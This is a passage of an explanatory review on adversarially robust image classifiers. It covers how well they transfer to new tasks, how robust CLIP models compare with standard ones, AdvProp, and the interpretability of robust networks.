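Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, trained four sizes of network on ImageNet, each in a standard version and in robust versions with ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. They transferred the networks to 12 other image collections and measured accuracy on unaltered pictures. The table compares the percentage accuracy of the best standard network with that of the best robust one.

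| New task | Frozen, standard | Frozen, robust | Fine-tuned, standard | Fine-tuned, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1 | 81.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3 | 95.5 | 97.7 | 98.7 |
| Car models | 44.5 | 51.4 | 91.4 | 91.4 |
| Aircraft models | 38.5 | 44.2 | 86.2 | 86.3 |
| Food | 65.7 | 69.3 | 88.6 | 89.1 |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 56.0 | 58.8 | 63.9 | 65.0 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 90.0 | 92.5 | 94.9 | 95.7 |
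| Bird species | 48.4 | 50.8 | 75.9 | 76.4 |
| Objects (Caltech-256) | 82.9 | 85.2 | 86.5 | 87.9 |
| Flower species | 91.8 | 92.1 | 97.1 | 96.9 |
| Pet breeds | 91.9 | 92.1 | 94.4 | 94.4 |
| Textures | 70.3 | 70.4 | 76.1 | 77.1 |

When the networks were frozen, the robust ones scored higher on all 12 tasks, by an average of 5.2 points. The two CIFAR collections account for more than half of that advantage, and the average over the other ten tasks is 2.7 points. Full fine-tuning made both kinds of network more accurate and reduced the average advantage to about three quarters of a point. After fine-tuning, the robust networks were clearly better on eight tasks and about level on the other four.

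These results are surprising because the robust networks were often worse at ImageNet itself. A ResNet-50 classified 75.8% of ImageNet pictures correctly after standard training and 62.8% after training with a budget of 3. But among networks trained with the same budget, those that did better on ImageNet also transferred better.

The comparison slightly favours robust networks, because Salman and colleagues had up to nine robust versions of each network to choose from and only one standard version. They chose the best budget with one set of fine-tuning runs and measured accuracy with another, which removes luck in fine-tuning but not this advantage.

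### Most of the gains need only a tiny budget

Except on the two CIFAR datasets, the frozen robust networks that transferred best were trained with perturbation budgets of 0.25 or less. The leaderboard's ImageNet attack can make changes at least 24 times as large, so these networks would offer little protection against it.

Here are the results for the widest network at two budgets, again with frozen weights and in per cent.

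| Task | Standard | Budget 0.05 | Budget 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (original task) | 77.9 | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 57.7 | 74.1 | 81.1 |
| Aircraft models | 35.7 | 44.1 | 40.9 |
| Food | 65.0 | 68.5 | 60.5 |
| Bird species | 45.5 | 49.7 | 39.9 |
| Pet breeds | 91.8 | 91.7 | 86.8 |
| Textures | 67.9 | 69.7 | 60.7 |

With a budget of 3, this network beat its standard version on only four of the 12 tasks.

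Even the gains at tiny budgets may not come from robustness. A budget of 0.01, spread evenly over a picture, changes each colour value by less than a hundredth of one step on the 0-to-255 scale. Yet training with that budget raised the widest network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 15 points, while the three narrower networks changed by about two points or less. Salman and colleagues conclude that robust networks benefit more from width, but some other difference in how the widest standard network turned out could also explain the jump. Without the widest network, the robust networks' average advantage outside the CIFAR collections falls to about 0.8 points.

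The large gains on CIFAR are more convincingly explained by the blurriness of the pictures, which the team enlarged from their tiny original size to ImageNet size. Training with a large budget teaches a network to ignore fine detail. This hurts when the task is telling bird species apart, but it matters little when the pictures have no fine detail to begin with.

To test this, Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures from the other collections to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. On pet breeds, a frozen standard ResNet-50 fell from 90.9% to 54.0%, while a robust one with a budget of 1 fell only from 87.8% to 70.2%. Large budgets now helped on the other tasks too. The team doesn't consider the explanation settled, but people who work with low-resolution cameras have a good reason to try a robust network.

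### Transfer with few pictures

Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better*, reached a similar conclusion by varying the amount of data for the new task. They started from one standard and three robust ResNet-50 networks and fine-tuned 14,400 copies on random subsets of six image collections. The best robust network, with an ℓ2 budget of 3, beat the standard one on all six, and its lead was largest when there were few training pictures. It also learned faster. With 3,200 pictures, it was ahead on every task after 11 passes through the data.

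The advantage was greatest for house numbers and handwritten Japanese characters, the tasks least like ImageNet. Both datasets contain tiny pictures, as do CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two of the other four datasets among the six. The results therefore fit the blurry-picture explanation and don't show that a budget of 3 would help with sharp photographs.

Utrera and colleagues suggest that robust networks rely more on shape and less on texture. They tested this with Stylized ImageNet, a set of pictures in which objects keep their shapes but take on the textures of paintings. The robust network classified 20.1% of these pictures correctly, and the standard one 11.4%. Fine-tuning on such pictures raised these figures to 64.2% and 36.1%.

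### Has the advantage survived in larger models?

Developers now have much better standard models to start from. CLIP models learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures and their captions, and can classify pictures by comparing them with class names, without training on the new task. One standard CLIP model identifies 89.6% of car models this way. Salman and colleagues' best frozen robust network got 51.4%, even though its last layer was trained on the task. Their frozen standard network got 44.5%, so robustness added seven points, while better pretraining added 45. The benefit of better pretraining varies by task, and the same CLIP model gets only 75.6% of flower species right.

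Robust training could still improve these larger models. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on attacked web pictures from the start. It classifies 74.8% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly and 60.0% under attack at 4/255. A standard CLIP model from OpenAI gets 76.6% and 0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that their models can replace standard ones in many cases.

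But ΔCLIP is larger than the OpenAI model and was trained on different data. A fairer comparison is with CLIPA-H/14, a standard model described in *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023), which is the same size as ΔCLIP and was trained on pictures from the same web collection. It gets 81.8% on ImageNet, seven points more than ΔCLIP. It was also trained on more than twice as many examples, so adversarial training may not account for the whole gap.

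Both models score 49.2% on a common test of finding the picture that matches a caption. ΔCLIP had extra computer-written captions, which may have made up for some of its disadvantage.

Wang and colleagues also used ΔCLIP as the image encoder in LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures. LLaVA did slightly worse with ΔCLIP than with OpenAI's CLIP on all seven benchmarks of ordinary performance, losing between 0.2 and 1.9 points on the six scored out of 100. These losses are small compared with the large gain in robustness, but they occurred even though ΔCLIP is the larger image model.

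These tests didn't fine-tune ΔCLIP on each new task, so they don't repeat the 2020 experiments exactly. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) is a closer parallel. It adds a robustness stage to pretrained speech models before anyone adapts them to a task. Over 12 combinations of model and task, this raised robust accuracy by an average of 46.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.1. If errors on clean and attacked inputs do equal harm, those averages give a break-even attack rate of 4.3%. That rate is low, but the defence is worthwhile only where attacks are more common than that.

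In theory, more data may not always remove the loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) analyses a simplified model that learns new tasks from examples in its input. Adversarial pretraining makes the model as robust as possible on those tasks, but can lower its clean accuracy even with unlimited data. The robust model also needs more examples of each task. The proof covers only classes whose data follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, so the result may not hold for photographs or speech.

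### Does the robustness carry over too?

A developer who reuses a robust network might hope to get a robust model for the new task without attacking it during training. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, worked out when this happens for a frozen network with a new last layer. Let g(x) be the representation of a picture, f(x)ⱼ the score for class j, and Wⱼ the weights that produce that score. An attack δ can't change the chosen label y if

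$$\lVert g(x+\delta)-g(x)\rVert_2\;\le\;\min_{j\ne y}\frac{|f(x)_y-f(x)_j|}{\lVert W_y-W_j\rVert_2}$$

The left side is how far the attack moves the representation, and the right side is how far the representation would have to move to change the predicted label. A stable representation therefore protects the new task if the classes are well separated in it.

In one set of tests, robustness transferred unevenly from a robust ImageNet network to other image datasets. Attacks raised the loss by only 0.14 on photographs of landscapes and buildings, but by 4.14 on CIFAR-10 and 9.4 on small pictures of clothing.

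Utrera and colleagues cite a finding by Shafahi and others that a network loses robustness as developers fine-tune more of its layers. A developer who fully fine-tunes a robust network for its higher accuracy may therefore end up with one that doesn't resist attacks.

Where robustness does carry over, it can save computing. The speech defence takes 18.9 processor-hours once for each pretrained model, plus 0.37 hours per task for an optional refinement. Full adversarial training takes 10.7 hours for every task, so the reusable defence uses less computing in total once there are two or more tasks. However, its robust accuracy averages 50.4% on the main model tested, compared with 63.0% for full adversarial training.

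### Natural changes in data

A model that relies on shapes might also cope better when ordinary pictures change, for example from photographs to drawings. The CLIP models allow two comparisons: CLIPA-H/14 with ΔCLIP, and OpenAI's CLIP with the same model after FARE, which briefly trains it on attacked ImageNet pictures. All figures are percentage accuracies on unattacked pictures.

| Test pictures | CLIPA-H/14, standard | ΔCLIP, robust | OpenAI CLIP, standard | Same model after FARE |
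|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.8 | 74.8 | 75.5 | 70.8 |
| Photographs chosen for difficulty (ImageNet-A) | 82.7 | 46.1 | 70.8 | 23.7 |
| Objects in unusual positions (ObjectNet) | 77.4 | 63.3 | 68.9 | 43.9 |
| Art and cartoons (ImageNet-R) | 94.4 | 91.3 | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Sketches | 72.8 | 68.3 | 59.6 | 56.7 |

The robust versions did worse on every test. The gap was smallest on sketches and art, where shape matters most and there is little natural texture. On difficult photographs they scored 37 and 47 points lower, a much larger gap than on ImageNet. Wang and colleagues suspect that short training on attacked ImageNet pictures makes a model fit ImageNet too closely. That can't explain ΔCLIP's losses, because ΔCLIP learned from varied web pictures throughout. Its shorter training may explain some of those losses.

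In driving tests by Lechner and colleagues, adversarial training also made cars drive worse in autumn and at night. Robustness to small worst-case changes can help with blur, missing texture or drawings, but a deployer can't count on it to help with new places, seasons or camera angles.

### Gradients that people can interpret

A developer can display a network's gradient as a picture of what the network responds to. For a standard network, the picture often looks like noise. Tsipras and colleagues found that the gradients of robust networks follow the visible features of objects more closely.

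Robust networks' representations are also easier to turn back into pictures. Salman and colleagues reprint examples by Engstrom and others, who started from one picture and changed it until its representation matched that of a second picture. The result looked roughly like the second picture when the network was robust, but not when it was standard.

Wang and colleagues saw an example of this in a robust version of LLaVA. They altered pictures to make the model write that financial markets were crashing and that the reader should sell stocks. With changes of up to 16/255, parts of that sentence seemed to appear as lettering in the pictures. To fool the robust model, the changes had to form something a person could recognise.

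The gradients of a robust network show what that network responds to, which is useful for studying networks. They are less useful to someone who has to explain the decisions of a deployed system, because they don't explain the answers of a more accurate standard model that uses other features. An organisation that wants the clearer explanations has to deploy the robust model and accept its extra mistakes.

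### Agreement with human perception

Utrera and colleagues identified the training pictures that most influenced a network's answer to each CIFAR-10 test picture. For the robust network, these were more often pictures that a person would consider similar to the test picture. The researchers compare this with the way people learn a new concept from examples that look alike.

Other evidence is weaker. In one test, people pick the odd one out of three objects, and a model is scored on how often it makes the same choice. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports scores of 50.7% for standard CLIP and 51.2% and 48.1% for two robust versions, so robust training made little difference.

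In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, a sympathetic review of the field, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) treat the closer match to human intuition as still unconfirmed. This match may also explain why attacks transferred so easily between robust networks in the tests by Awad and colleagues.

### Making and editing pictures

A developer can use the procedure behind an attack to make pictures with a robust classifier, because the procedure can add visible features of a chosen class. Santurkar and others made pictures this way in 2019 with a single robust classifier. Utrera and colleagues report that Engstrom and others could also edit a picture in ways people understand by moving its representation in carefully chosen directions.

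These results support the idea that robust networks represent more of what people see in images. They are a poor reason to deploy a robust classifier in 2026, since developers who need images can use generative models. A photo-editing program could also use a robust network for editing and a standard one for classification.

### Using attacks to raise ordinary accuracy

Some methods train on adversarial examples purely to make a model more accurate on ordinary pictures. The best known is AdvProp, which Xie, Tan and colleagues introduced in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019). It changes how networks handle a mixture of ordinary and attacked pictures.

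Many networks contain batch normalisation, a step that rescales internal signals using their average and spread over a group of pictures. Attacked pictures produce different averages and spreads from ordinary ones, so a mixed group gives values that suit neither. AdvProp uses one set of normalisation layers for ordinary pictures and another for attacked ones, and shares all the other weights. After training, it discards the normalisation layers for attacked pictures.

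AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, one of the most accurate networks of its time, from 84.5% to 85.2%. It helped more on unusual pictures, raising accuracy from 37.7% to 44.7% on ImageNet-A and from 21.8% to 26.6% on Stylized ImageNet. The network's error score on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures fell from 59.4 to 52.9. Small networks gained less on ordinary pictures, at most 0.4 points.

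The training attacks changed each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255 in the main tests, and the network also trained on every picture unaltered. When Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 on attacked pictures alone, its accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. Separate normalisation for the two kinds of picture wasn't always necessary, since EfficientNet-B7 reached 85.1% without it. But on four ResNet networks, mixing the pictures without it lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 3.2 points, while AdvProp, which uses it, raised accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points.

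AdvProp doesn't make the finished network robust, because the network keeps only the normalisation layers for ordinary pictures. Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, tested both sets of layers in a ResNet-152. With the layers for ordinary pictures, it got 79.3% of unaltered pictures right, slightly more than a standard network. With the layers for attacked pictures, it got 38.3% right under a 2,000-step attack, almost as many as a network trained only on attacked pictures. *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) confirms that using the ordinary layers sacrifices robustness, while using the others sacrifices accuracy on unaltered pictures.

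*Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) points out that, to get both accuracy and robustness, a deployer would have to know which pictures are attacks. Hou and Liu's Threat Conditional Network has the same problem.

AdvProp also takes more computing. With a five-step attack, each batch needs about seven forward and backward passes through the network instead of one. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) reports that cutting AdvProp's training to fit an ordinary computing budget severely lowered its accuracy, and offers a version that needs less computing. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) reports that other methods that use adversarial examples have also raised clean accuracy, including on questions about pictures. These gains give developers a reason to generate attacks during training,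 but the resulting model may be as easy to attack as any other.

### When a robust starting point is worth using

The evidence supports training some robust networks for others to build on. One laboratory pays for the training, and developers who download the network can fine-tune it with the same amount of computing as a standard one. A developer with a small collection of blurry or unusual pictures can fine-tune both and keep whichever makes fewer mistakes on pictures held back for testing. With sharp photographs or a large modern model, the robust network is less likely to be the better choice.

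Better transfer does not help someone who uses a robust classifier on the task it was trained for. Bunzel found that the most robust model in each leaderboard setting was 4.0 to 21.0 points less accurate than the best standard model available in the year the robust model came out. A company that sorts photographs into ImageNet's classes would have to accept that loss, even if the same network transferred well to aircraft or food.
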